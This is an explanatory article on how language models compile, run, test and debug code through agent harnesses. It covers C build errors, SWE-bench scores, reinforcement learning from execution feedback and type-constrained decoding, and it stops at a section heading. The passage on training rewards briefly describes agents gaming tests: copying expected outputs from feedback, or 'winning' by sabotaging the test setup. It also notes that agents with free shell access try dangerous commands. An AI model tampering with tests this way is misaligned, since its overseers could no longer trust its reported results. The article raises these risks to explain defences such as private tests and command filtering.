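# From generated code to working software: how language models compile, run, debug and verify programs

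## The steps between source text and a working program

A computer program usually starts as source code, which is text in a programming language such as C or Python. People can read source code, but a processor cannot execute it directly. Tools first check the text, translate it into machine instructions and join it to the other code it needs. Then someone has to run the result, compare what it does with what they wanted, and find the cause of any difference. Language models, which take in text and produce text, now write a great deal of source code. Their code goes through the same steps as a human programmer's, because a compiler treats a file the same way whoever wrote it.

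The steps are easy to see in C, which keeps them separate. The manual for GCC (the GNU Compiler Collection), a free and widely used compiler, lists four stages: preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking. One command normally runs all four. Preprocessing copies in header files, which declare functions defined elsewhere. Compilation proper translates source code towards machine instructions and includes two checks. Parsing breaks the text into names, numbers, operators and punctuation and fits them to the grammar of the language. Type checking works out what kind of value each expression holds (such as a whole number or a pointer, which is the address of something in memory) and whether each operation accepts values of that kind. A fault that either check finds is a compile error, and one that concerns the kinds of values is also a type error.

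The assembler then writes an object file, which holds machine instructions with blanks wherever the code refers to something in another file. The linker fills in the blanks and produces an executable, a file the machine can run directly. Building is the whole process applied to a real project, which has many source files and relies on outside libraries, called dependencies.

### An average in C

The following program computes the average of an array of integers. It sits in two files. The first is `average.c`:

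```c
int average(const int *values, int count)
{
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        sum += values[i];
    return sum / count;
}
```

The second, `main.c`, calls it:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int average(const int *values, int count);

int main(void)
{
    int marks[] = {70, 80, 90};
    printf("%d\n", average(marks, 3));
    return 0;
}
```

The command `gcc main.c average.c` builds the program, which correctly prints 80. It already contains three faults, though, and three more are easy to add.

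Start with an added one. Delete the semicolon at the end of line 6 of `average.c` and parsing fails:

```
average.c:6:23: error: expected ';' before '}' token
```

The message gives the file, line, column, severity and a description of the error. Current versions of GCC also print the offending line, with the missing semicolon shown beneath the place where it belongs (Red Hat, 2025). GCC used to report this error on the next line, at the closing brace, because a C statement can span several lines and the parser finds nothing illegal until the brace. Malcolm (2017), in *C/C++: add fix-it hints for various missing symbols*, proposed moving the error back to where the semicolon should go. The position in an error message is therefore where the tool detected a problem, which may not be where the mistake is.

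Now restore the semicolon and swap the arguments in `main.c`, writing `average(3, marks)`. The grammar is fine. The types are not, since the function expects a pointer first and a whole number second:

```
main.c:8:28: error: passing argument 1 of 'average' makes
pointer from integer without a cast [-Wint-conversion]
```

A matching error follows for argument 2. In Red Hat's *Usability improvements in GCC 9* (2019), the same message appears as a warning, which does not stop the compiler from producing its output. GCC 14 made it an error, so the compiler produces no output file. According to GCC's porting notes, programmers found these warnings easy to ignore and ended up with bugs that were hard to diagnose. Whether a program compiles therefore depends on the compiler and its version as well as on the code. Type checking also doesn't catch every mistake. The call `average(marks, 4)` passes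 because 4 is a valid integer, although the array has only three elements.

The third added fault is in neither file. Type `gcc main.c` and forget to name `average.c`. Line 3 of `main.c` declares the function, which amounts to a promise that a definition exists somewhere, and the compiler accepts the promise. It has to: as Old Dominion University's *How do I fix errors involving undeclared/undefined names?* points out, the definition might be in some other file that the programmer is about to compile. The linker is the first tool in a position to notice:

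```
main.c:8: undefined reference to `average'
collect2: error: ld returned 1 exit status
```

Here `ld` is the linker. The compiler reports undeclared names and the linker reports undefined ones, and the two errors need different repairs. In this case both source files are correct and the command needs to be changed. The linker matches only names, so an ordinary C link would still succeed if `average.c` defined `average` with quite different parameters, though GCC has options that extend type checks across files.

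Some linking waits until the program starts. Many executables contain only a list of the shared libraries they need, and the system loads those libraries at launch. The open textbook Dive into Systems shows the error that appears when a library is missing: `error while loading shared libraries`, then the file's name and `cannot open shared object file`. So a program can build on one machine and fail to start on another because their environments differ. The environment is the operating system, tools, libraries and settings that a program needs to build and run.

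### Faults that survive the build

The remaining three faults were in the program from the beginning, and GCC builds it without an error. To run a program is to load the executable into memory and have the processor carry out its instructions on some particular input. Change the call to `average(marks, 0)`, an empty array, and line 6 divides zero by zero. On an ordinary Intel or AMD machine the operating system kills the program and the terminal shows:

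```
Floating point exception (core dumped)
```

No floating-point number is involved. The signal's name is historical, and according to the GNU C Library's *Program Error Signals*, the signal covers all fatal arithmetic errors, including integer division by zero. The core dump is a file that records the program's state when it crashed, so that a programmer can examine it later. This message is much less informative than the compiler's because it gives no file or line number and uses a misleading name for the error.

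On other hardware, dividing by zero may produce no error message. According to Arm's description of its 64-bit signed divide instruction, reproduced in kib.kiev.ua's *SDIV (quotient)* (2026), the instruction writes zero and the program continues. Arm's *Divide and Conquer* describes the same behaviour for the older ARMv7-A design. On these processors the program would most likely print 0 for the average of nothing and finish normally, so a clean run on one machine is weak evidence that the program will run cleanly on another. C allows both the crash and the 0 because it leaves division by zero undefined, and a compiler may assume it never happens. GCC developer Richard Biener told a user who wanted a crash that this makes it difficult to get one reliably, and pointed to a compiler option that inserts an explicit check.

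Calling `average(marks, 4)` on an array of three marks is worse, because the program reads whatever lies in memory after the third mark. The system raises its memory-access signal only when a program reads far enough outside its own memory for the protection hardware to detect it, and one element past the end is usually not far enough. The program will probably produce a wrong number without reporting an error.

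Testing checks for wrong results by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the output with the expected output. The source of the expected output is called the test oracle. It can be, for example, a value that someone worked out by hand or a second program that people trust. When `average` is called on 3 and 4, it returns 3 because C discards the fraction when dividing two integers; IBM's *Division operator /* gives 7 / 4 as 1. The program doesn't crash, so only a person checking the result or a test with 3.5 as the expected value will catch the discrepancy. Whether 3 is wrong depends on the specification, the statement of what the program must do. If it asks for the average rounded towards zero, 3 is correct.

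The obvious repair, changing the function's return type from `int` to `double` (C's usual type for fractional numbers), compiles without errors or warnings but doesn't fix the result. The function returns 3.0 because it still divides integers and only then converts the result. The programmer has to convert before dividing, with `(double)sum / count`. With that change, dividing for an empty array on ordinary hardware yields the special value "not a number" instead of crashing, which may make the fault harder to notice.

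The last fault is overflow. An `int` on common machines has 32 bits and a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. Two values of 2,000,000,000 each fit, but their sum does not. In the original program, the sum usually wraps round to −294,967,296, so the function reports an average of −147,483,648. C leaves this case undefined too, and the hardware normally doesn't report an error. SAS documents that, in its own C compiler, integer overflow never causes a signal and the program keeps the low 32 bits and reads them as a signed number.

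Suppose a small test suite checks that the average of 70, 80 and 90 is 80, that the average of a single 5 is 5, and that the average of −4 and 4 is 0. All three tests pass, yet about a quarter of all possible two-element arrays cause an overflow. The suite misses this fault because people pick small, convenient numbers. A handful of pairs drawn at random from the full range would probably have exposed it.

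Debugging means finding why a program fails and fixing it. In this example, the absurd negative average appears when `main.c` prints the result, but the error occurs on line 5 of `average.c`, and the best fix is to give `sum` a 64-bit type on line 3.

No test suite will try every array, but a short argument shows that 64 bits are enough to hold the sum of any of them. An array has fewer than 2³¹ elements, each with an absolute value of at most 2³¹, so the absolute value of the sum stays below 2⁶², and a signed 64-bit integer holds values up to 2⁶³ − 1. Formal verification turns such arguments into a machine-checked proof that a program meets a formal specification for all allowed inputs. Somebody must specify that `count` is above zero, or the proof will fail. Even with a proof, the specification itself can be incomplete or wrong.

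### The same function in Python

C is a compiled language, so its source code is translated into an executable before the program runs. Python is an interpreted language, which means the programmer gives the source file to another program, the interpreter, which carries it out. The standard interpreter first parses the whole file and translates it into an internal code, so a missing bracket causes a `SyntaxError` before any line runs. Most other checks happen only when execution reaches the line.

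In Python the function is one line, `return sum(values) / len(values)`. Calling it on the number 3 raises `TypeError: 'int' object is not iterable`, but only when that call runs. A misspelt function name, which C's compiler or linker would reject, also raises a `NameError` only when the line runs, which may be months after release if the line is on a rarely used branch. Separate type checkers exist for Python, but running them is optional. The faults that went unreported in C are milder in Python. An empty list always raises `ZeroDivisionError`, 3 and 4 average to 3.5, and integers grow as needed instead of overflowing. Starting without an error is therefore weaker evidence that a Python program works than compiling is for a C program, so Python programs depend more on tests.

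### What a pass rules out

A program has to parse before a compiler can check its types, and it has to link before anyone can run it. A failure at any of these points stops the process. A pass only allows the next attempt. The smallest demonstration is this complete C program:

```c
int main(void) { return 0; }
```

A program that does nothing can still parse, type-check, link, run and end with the exit status that by convention means success. Similarly, an `average` function whose whole body is `return 80;` passes a test suite whose only case is the marks 70, 80 and 90.

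A check can also reject a program that would have behaved properly. Old C programs that had run for years despite compiler warnings stopped building when GCC 14 turned those warnings into errors. Many C projects begin their build by compiling small probe programs to find out what the system offers. According to GCC's porting notes, a probe may now fail for a reason unrelated to its purpose, and the build then tends to drop the feature the probe was checking for, along with that feature's tests. The build succeeds and the remaining tests pass, even though the feature is missing.

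Compilers can also catch some faults that would otherwise appear only at run time. GCC has an optional static analyser, which follows possible paths through the source without running it and can warn of an infinite loop or the use of memory that the program has already released. Red Hat (2026) reports that in GCC 16 the analyser handles small C++ examples, but on complex C++ code it can reach its analysis limit after covering only a fraction of the program and give up. This leaves bugs unreported, so the absence of warnings does not show that a program is free of them.

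### Writing code one token at a time

A language model does none of this checking when it writes. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket, a run of spaces. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The probability of a whole program is the product of these steps:

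P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No term in that product comes from a compiler. After `return sum / count`, a semicolon is overwhelmingly likely because one nearly always follows in the code the model learned from. After `average(`, the name `marks` is more likely than `3` if the declaration is in view, since the model has learned how calls tend to match declarations. These learned patterns are often very reliable, and training that rewards code for compiling or passing tests can strengthen them, but no compiler has yet checked this particular file. A model can also check its own code in writing before it answers, which often helps, though that check is also generated text. Whether the program works also depends on facts outside the text, such as which files the build command names, which libraries the machine has, and how large the real inputs will be.

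A small chance of error per token can become a large chance of error over a long program. Suppose, for illustration, that each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the build, independently of the rest. A program of 1,000 tokens then builds about 90 per cent of the time, and one of 50,000 tokens less than 1 per cent. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show why a long program needs checking along the way, even when its writer is very good. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tools that turn one prompt into one piece of code from agents, which connect a model to software that runs compilers and tests and returns their output for another attempt.

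The table lists what each check can report to a programmer or an agent, using the faults in `average` where they fit.

| Step | What it catches | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Broken grammar: the missing semicolon | Wrong types, missing definitions, wrong logic |
| Type checking | Values of the wrong kind: the swapped arguments | A wrong value of the right kind: a count of 4 for three marks |
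| Linking | Names with no definition: `average.c` left out | A definition that does the wrong thing |
| Running | Missing shared libraries; crashes on the input used, such as an empty array on an Intel machine | Wrong output that nobody checks; faults on other inputs or machines |
| Testing | Wrong output on tested inputs: 3 where the test expects 3.5 | Faults on untested inputs, such as the overflow; mistakes in the expected values |
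| Formal verification | Any departure from the formal specification, on every allowed input | Requirements that the specification omits or gets wrong |

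## How a model that only writes text gets to run commands

A model that leaves a semicolon out of a C file can get the compiler's error message only if another program runs the compiler and adds the message to the text the model reads next. That program is called the harness, and the model and harness together make up an agent.

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software around a model that supplies tools, sandboxes, memory, permission limits and feedback. It lists reasoning and planning separately, as abilities of the model. People say "Claude ran the tests" when Claude, a model, wrote a command for running tests and Claude Code, a harness, had the computer execute it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* states, "Without tools, Claude can only respond with text."

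### One turn of the loop

The mechanism is easiest to see in a very small harness. mini-SWE-agent, which comes from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, gives the model a single tool: bash, a standard program for typing commands to a computer. Through bash one can search files, edit them, start a compiler or run tests. The harness first sends the model its instructions, the task and some facts about the machine. Under those instructions every reply must contain some reasoning and exactly one command, in a marked block. The harness finds the block by matching a text pattern, passes the command to the operating system, adds the output to the text so far and calls the model again. In outline:

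```
history = [instructions, task]
repeat until the step limit or cost limit:
    reply = model(history)            # the model's only part
    add reply to history
    command = the marked block in reply
    if there is not exactly one block:
        add a reminder of the format to history
    else if command is the agreed finishing command:
        stop and hand over the changed files
    else:
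        output, status = run command in sandbox, with a time limit
        add status and shorten(output) to history
```

Here `status` is the command's exit status, which is zero for success.

Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, printed a complete session. The task concerned the Collatz conjecture: take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, keep going, and you will supposedly always reach 1. The agent had to test this and find the starting number up to a million with the longest sequence. Without the model's reasoning and most of the output, the session looks like this:

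```
$ ls -la
....
$ grep -RIn "collatz" . || true

$ cat <<'EOF' > collatz.py
  [a Python script of about 40 lines]
EOF
python3 collatz.py
  [...]
Longest chain starting number <= 1000000: 837799 with length 525
```

The model wrote the commands and the script, and the machine produced the rest. The first command lists the files in the folder, and the second searches them for existing Collatz code and finds none. The third saves a new script and runs it. The model wrote the finishing command in a fourth reply. The number 837,799 is well known, and a model could probably have given it from memory, but here a program computed it by working through a million cases in 1.12 seconds. The script also printed that every number had reached 1. That line is a fixed string, but the program prints it only after each sequence has hit a number already known to lead to 1. A counterexample would have kept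 the script running until the harness's time limit.

Anthropic describes a session in which a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests. Claude requests a test run and gets back three failures. It then requests the source file and the test file, writes an edit, and requests a second run, and all three tests pass. Its last reply contains no request, so the harness ends the session. A limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped the session before the edit.

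Many harnesses replace the marked block with a more structured format. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, the model names a tool and gives its arguments in JSON, a common notation for data. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a request to a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the folder to run it in. The model still writes this request as text. In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues use the simpler marked block and expect no loss of performance.

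### What the harness has to take care of

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole history every time. If each turn adds m tokens, the model reads m × k(k + 1)/2 tokens in total over k turns. Fifty turns of 1,000 tokens come to 1,275,000. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends grows quadratically, but the provider can reuse its earlier computation if the new text begins with an exact copy of the old text, so the computation grows roughly linearly. An early version of Codex listed some of its tools in a varying order, which prevented this reuse. The history must also fit in the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows past a threshold.

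One build can print more text than fits in the model's context window, so harnesses shorten long output, often by keeping the beginning and the end. Keeping both ends is useful because the first error in a C build often causes the later ones, while Python prints the name of the exception on the last line of its error report.

Some commands never return. For example, a model that opens the text editor vim gets stuck, because vim waits for keystrokes. Lieret and colleagues' harness stops any command still running after 30 seconds and appends an error message, so the model can try something else. It also starts a fresh shell for every command, so changing folder in one command has no effect on the next. They found this hardly limiting, and suspect that having less hidden state to track may even help.

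Generated commands can damage the machine they run on, so they are usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do outside it. In mini-SWE-agent, replacing one function call moves execution from the user's own machine into a container (a sealed-off file system with its own programs). Claude Code can also ask the user for approval, and if the user refuses, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, but tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training such agents, warns that an agent with free use of bash will try dangerous commands, and recommends filtering what it may run.

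### The argument that a model cannot do a programmer's job

Some people conclude from all this that a language model could never replace a programmer. Set out in full, the argument goes:

1. A language model takes in text and gives out text.
2. To compile or run a program, a machine has to carry out operations, and text about those operations does not carry them out.
3. So a language model cannot compile or run code.
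4. A programmer's work includes finding out what code does by compiling and running it.
5. Whatever cannot do part of a programmer's work is no substitute for a programmer.
6. So a language model is no substitute for a programmer.

Steps 1 to 3 are right about the model taken alone. It can predict what a program will print, but it does so without running the program. Step 4 is also hard to deny, because the build missed so many of the faults in `average`.

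The argument fails at step 5, where "cannot do" has two possible meanings. If it means "cannot do without a machine", step 5 also rules out every human programmer, since nobody compiles a real C program on paper. Programmers run `gcc` and read its output. If it means "cannot get done, even with a machine", a model with a harness passes, because its commands start compilers.

A person can operate a computer directly, while a model needs a program called a harness to do it, so the model should not get all the credit. The compiler does the same work for both. In mini-SWE-agent, the harness extracts the model's command, executes it, records what happened and enforces the limits. Without that record, the model would start from nothing at every step. Somebody also had to install the harness and state the task. But the model picks which file to open, guesses why a test fails and writes the repair.

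The argument therefore supports only the claim that a model without a harness is no substitute for a programmer with a computer, which is narrower than step 6. The fair comparison is between the programmer and the agent, and reasoning about text and machines can't determine its outcome.

Two published versions make broader claims. Mind Matters (2025) held that models do not understand what code does or is meant to do, so they often find it nearly impossible to identify logic errors, as opposed to syntax errors, and people would have to take over the debugging. This prediction about performance can be tested. A piece in Communications of the ACM claims that no AI could ever be the programmer, because it would have to execute an algorithm to verify it and would then run into the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether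 the program will eventually stop. But his result does not rule out deciding this for particular programs. The loop in `average` plainly stops after `count` rounds, and most code that people want is similarly tractable. Human programmers have no general method for the hard cases either, and like the harness, they stop waiting after a while.

### From the evaluators' sandbox to a bare shell

Language models could write code before they were connected to systems that ran it and returned the results to them. In 2021, OpenAI introduced the first Codex, a model trained on public code. To score it, OpenAI's researchers had it write short Python functions and ran them in a sandbox against tests, but they did not return the results to the model. In 2023, OpenAI added a code interpreter to ChatGPT, which let the model write Python, have OpenAI's servers run it, and read the result before answering.

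In 2024, SWE-agent applied the loop to whole software projects. Its developers thought a shell made for people would suit a model badly, so they built special commands: a viewer that shows about a hundred lines of a file at a time, a search that limits its results, and an editor that rejects edits with broken syntax. Claude Code followed in February 2025, and the Codex harness, which reused the name of the 2021 model, in April. Both products work on the user's own files and include a shell among their tools.

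SWE-agent's developers later dropped most of its interface in a newer harness, *mini-swe-agent*. They write in its PyPI description that as models became more capable, they no longer needed much of the special tooling. Its advertised size is about 100 lines of Python, but that counts only the loop. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole program at about 9,000 lines.

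Tools made for people have turned out to be enough for fixing ordinary bugs in Python projects. This casts some doubt on the claim by Wang and colleagues (2025) that agents need finer access to the internal states of compilers and debuggers to diagnose failures, because these tools hide those states for the convenience of human users. The claim may still be right for difficult builds.

### SWE-bench

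The evidence for that last claim comes mostly from SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023. Each of its 2,294 tasks starts from an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. An issue is a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the developers resolved it, and has to resolve the issue by changing the code. The graders then run the project's tests. The tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. The tests that came with the fix are called hidden tests because the agent never sees them. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked.

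| Date | System | Task set | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude 2, writing a fix in one go without running anything | Full, 2,294 tasks | about 2% |
| March 2024 | SWE-agent | Full, 2,294 tasks | 12.47% |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified, 500 tasks | 65% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent | Verified, 500 tasks | 76.8% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent | Verified, 500 tasks | 97% |

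The first figure is from the paper that introduced the benchmark. The next two are milestones listed on the SWE-bench site, and the fourth, reported by Willison, is from a run by the benchmark's maintainers. The last is from *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), dated 1 September, by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores have no room left to rise. Claude Opus 5 used about 1.09 million tokens per task and cost $1.29. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a point of it for $0.10.

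The switch from the full set to Verified makes the rise in these percentages look steeper than it was, because checkers had removed unfair or unclear tasks from Verified. Most of the remaining tasks are small. Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty lists 455 of the 500 at under an hour of work and only three at more than four hours. All are in Python, and by Willison's count 231 come from a single project, the web framework Django. The developers' fixes have been public on GitHub for years, so a model may have seen some of them in training, and the score doesn't show whether it remembered a fix or worked it out. Some of the tests are also faulty.

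Even so, the prediction in Mind Matters that models cannot find errors of logic has not held up. A typical SWE-bench issue concerns such an error, in code that parses and runs but does the wrong thing. On the 42 tasks that Vals AI places between one and four hours, GPT-5 from August 2025 solved 26 per cent and Claude Opus 5 solved 90 per cent. Memory may account for some of these results, but it would have to account for nearly all of them for the prediction to be right.

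### Where the ability lies

The same table from Vals AI allows a rough test of the claim that the harness, rather than the model, accounts for the results. Nearly every model in it ran in mini-SWE-agent, with bash as the only tool, and those models' scores range from 7.8 per cent, for a model named Command A, to 97 per cent. Because they all used the same harness, it cannot explain the 89-point difference.

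One can also keep the model and change the harness, though Vals AI did this for only a few:

| Model | Harness | Solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |
| GPT 5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 |

The thin harness scores three to six points higher each time, but that doesn't necessarily make it the better harness. Claude Code and Codex spent at most half as much money per task and finished in about a quarter of the time, so they may have let the model do less. The figures do show that a harness doesn't need elaborate tools to score high on this kind of task.

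The documentation of OpenJarvis' *mini_swe_agent*, a small port of the harness, gives rough success rates for frontier models of 30 per cent when they have no loop and must write the fix blind, and 77 per cent when they can read files, run tests and retry. If these figures are close, access to the machine adds more than 40 percentage points, and the refinement of that access hardly matters.

The harness is necessary and takes little work to build, and the difference between a poor agent and a good one is mostly in the model. Part of that difference is skill at using a loop, which models did not always have. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o three attempts at each of a set of programming-contest problems. It solved 25.3 per cent with three separate attempts and 24.3 per cent when it saw the test results of its earlier attempts before trying again, so the execution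 feedback did not help.

### Training on execution results

Gehring and colleagues, who worked at Meta, traced this to the model's training, which they set out to change. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, describes the underlying gap: models learn from enormous amounts of source code as text, but from very little about what that code does when it runs. Reinforcement learning from execution results supplies the missing part. The trainer gives the model a problem that has tests, lets it write an attempt, runs the tests and converts the outcome into a numerical reward. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens in better-rewarded attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. Over many thousands of repetitions, the habits that tend to precede a pass become more likely, without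 the trainer having to work out which token caused a test to fail.

In RLEF (reinforcement learning with execution feedback) the model gets up to three attempts at a problem. After each one the harness runs a few public tests and, if any fails, adds the results to the conversation. When the public tests pass or the attempts run out, a larger set of private tests helps decide the reward. The private tests matter because a model could otherwise copy the expected outputs from the feedback into its next program. The reward for each reply is

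R = r − β × log( π(reply) / ρ(reply) )

where

- r = 1 if the session ends and all tests pass,
- r = −1 if the session ends and any test fails,
- r = −0.2 if the reply contains no valid code,
- r = 0 otherwise.

Here π(reply) is the probability that the model in training gives to its reply, given the conversation so far, and ρ(reply) is the probability that the original model would have given it. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the original, and the constant β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a first attempt is valid code that fails a public test, the second contains no valid code, and the third passes everything. Without the drift term, the rewards are 0, −0.2 and 1, for a total of 0.8.

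Gehring and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on about 12,700 contest problems. They tested them on 165 others, always with a budget of three attempts:

| Model | Three separate attempts | Three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
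| 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

The small model shows the value of feedback more clearly, because training made it slightly worse without feedback, so its whole gain came from using feedback. The researchers checked this by giving the trained models test results from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem, and their ability to repair their own programs dropped sharply. The models had therefore learned to use the content of the feedback, not just to make better use of extra tries. Part of the skill carried over to two easier sets of Python problems outside their training data, where training raised the 70B model's score with feedback from 75.0 to 80.4 per cent on one set and from 70.2 to 72.2 per cent on the other. Training helped less when the 70B model could make 100 attempts and submit ten of them, raising its score only from 50.3 to 54.5 per cent. The researchers suspect this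 is because trained models produce less varied programs.

Later work moved from contest problems to whole projects. Jain describes DeepSWE, a 2025 system whose only reward during training came from a project's test suite. It solved 42.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on the first try, and 59 per cent with 16 tries per task and a method for picking the best one.

Projects make the reward sparser, because a session may take 40 steps and earn a single 0 or 1 at the end. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, work out what this does to a popular training method, group relative policy optimisation. The trainer samples several sessions on the same task and scores each against the rest of its group:

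A = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Training adjusts the weights according to A, the advantage. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If two of eight sessions pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if one session found the right file and nearly fixed the bug while another made no progress. Hard tasks, from which the model could learn the most, are the most likely to produce such groups.

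To address this, they have the model compare pairs of its own failed sessions while it can see the correct fix. They then turn the ranking into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a failure can never earn as much as a pass. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, solved 34.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with this addition and 32.1 per cent with test results alone. Each figure averages three evaluation runs that varied by about a point, so the gain is probably real but small. On SWE-bench-Live, a separate set of issues, the same two versions solved only 8.1 and 6.3 per cent, respectively.

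A simpler way to get a training signal from failures is to reward the model for the fraction of tests passed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly gives this as RLEF's reward, though other trainers could use it. Its obvious weakness is that an incorrect program can still get some reward. On the three tests of `average` in the previous section, a function that always returns 80 would get a third of the full reward, whereas RLEF's formula would give it −1. The guide also says that a model cannot fool a test suite if the tests are well written. That is a big condition, and even good tests are no protection if the agent can alter them. *What Broke & Why*, whose agent trained on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, gives this risk as a second reason for filtering commands, since the agent may otherwise "win" by sabotaging the test setup.

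It is hard to say how much of the rise to 97 per cent came from this kind of training, because the companies behind the top models do not publish their full methods. Model size alone does not explain the rise. After Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on test results for 270 steps, it solved 34.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.8 27B, a later and slightly smaller model from the same family, solved 86 per cent in Vals AI's run. The harnesses and settings differed, but in earlier comparisons changing the harness moved scores by a few points, so most of the gap must come from the newer model's training.

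## Preventing syntax and type errors while the code is being written

Constrained decoding can in principle rule out faulty tokens, whereas reinforcement learning only makes them less likely. Normally, the model computes probabilities for the next token and ordinary software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a checker that examines each picked token before it joins the program. If no valid program could begin with the resulting text, the software discards the token and picks another.

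A program can be valid in two senses. It is well-formed if it parses, and well-typed if it also passes type checking, which here includes checking that every name is declared. The C call `average(3, marks)` from the first section is well-formed but not well-typed.

### Checking an unfinished program

The checker has to determine whether unfinished code can still become a valid program. An ordinary compiler cannot do this, because it expects a finished file. For example, while a model is writing the function `average`, the text at some point ends in `return sum / cou`. A compiler would reject that text, although a few more characters would make it correct.

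Let L be the set of all valid programs in a language, and let s∘s′ mean the text s followed by the text s′. The prefix language of L is

Lᵖ = { s | there is some s′ such that s∘s′ is in L }

The text ending in `return sum / cou` belongs to Lᵖ. If it ended in `return sum / )` it would not, since nothing written afterwards could repair it. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, generate a program as follows:

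```
program = empty text
repeat:
    p = model's probabilities for the next token
    repeat:
        pick a token t at random according to p
        if t is the end marker and program is in L:
            return program
        if t is an ordinary token and program + t is in Lᵖ:
            add t to program and leave the inner loop
        otherwise set p[t] to 0 and rescale p to add up to 1
```

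The procedure starts with an empty text, which can become a valid program, and accepts a token only if the text can still become one. It returns only valid programs, so its output will compile if the checker is correct. But it may never return anything, because a text can remain completable at every step and still grow forever.

Rescaling can make an unlikely token certain to be chosen. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the checker rejects the first two, rescaling raises the third token's probability from 0.1 to 1.

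The extra work is modest because the model computes its probabilities only once per token, however many picks the checker rejects. With Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the first pick passed 99.4 per cent of the time. Across all the models in the study, the typical time per program rose by 39 per cent on one set of problems and 52 per cent on the other.

### Finding an expression of the right type

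Earlier checkers mostly enforced grammar, which is a weak condition. *ChopChop* (2025), which presents a system for enforcing stricter constraints, shows a model under a grammar check producing ordinary prose that happened to parse as a program.

Mündler and colleagues added types. They worked with TypeScript, which is JavaScript (the main language of web pages) with types that a compiler checks. In their example, a model is writing a function that tests whether a piece of text holds a whole number, and has got this far:

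```typescript
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`Number` converts the text to a number, so `num` has the type `number`. `parseInt` reads a whole number out of a string, which is a piece of text, so its first argument must have the type `string`. Here are five ways to go on:

| Next text | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | The bracket is still open |
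| `ber` | accepts | rejects | There is no declaration of `number` as a variable |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is a number, and a program cannot call a number |
| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | `parseInt` would receive a number instead of a string |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | It converts the number to a string |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B, an open model from Meta, wrote `, 10)` and the program did not compile. With the type check, it wrote `.toString()`. Plain JavaScript would have run the rejected call without trouble because it converts the number to a string automatically, so the type check prevented only a compile error here.

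The hard part is that the checker has to approve the dot in `.toString()` before the rest exists. `num` has the wrong type, so the checker must find out whether further operations could turn it into a string. It searches a graph in which each node is a type and each edge is an operation that leads from one type to another:

1. Start at the type of the expression so far, here `number`. If it is the required type, the search succeeds.
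2. Mark this type as visited, to avoid going round in circles.
3. For each operation the type allows (an operator, a member such as `.toString`, or a function call), work out the resulting type and repeat the search from there.
4. If no route reaches the required type, reject the token.

In the example, `.toString` leads from `number` to a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function leads to `string`, so the search succeeds after two edges.

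The search could also run forever. Functions in TypeScript have a member `valueOf`, which is itself a function that returns the original one and has its own `valueOf`, and so on through ever more complicated types. The researchers therefore made the search skip most types that are more complicated than both the start and the goal. This guarantees that the search stops, but sometimes makes it miss a route and reject a valid program. Their checker also leaves out parts of TypeScript. It has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with about 427,000 in the official compiler.

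### Many fewer compile errors, slightly more correct programs

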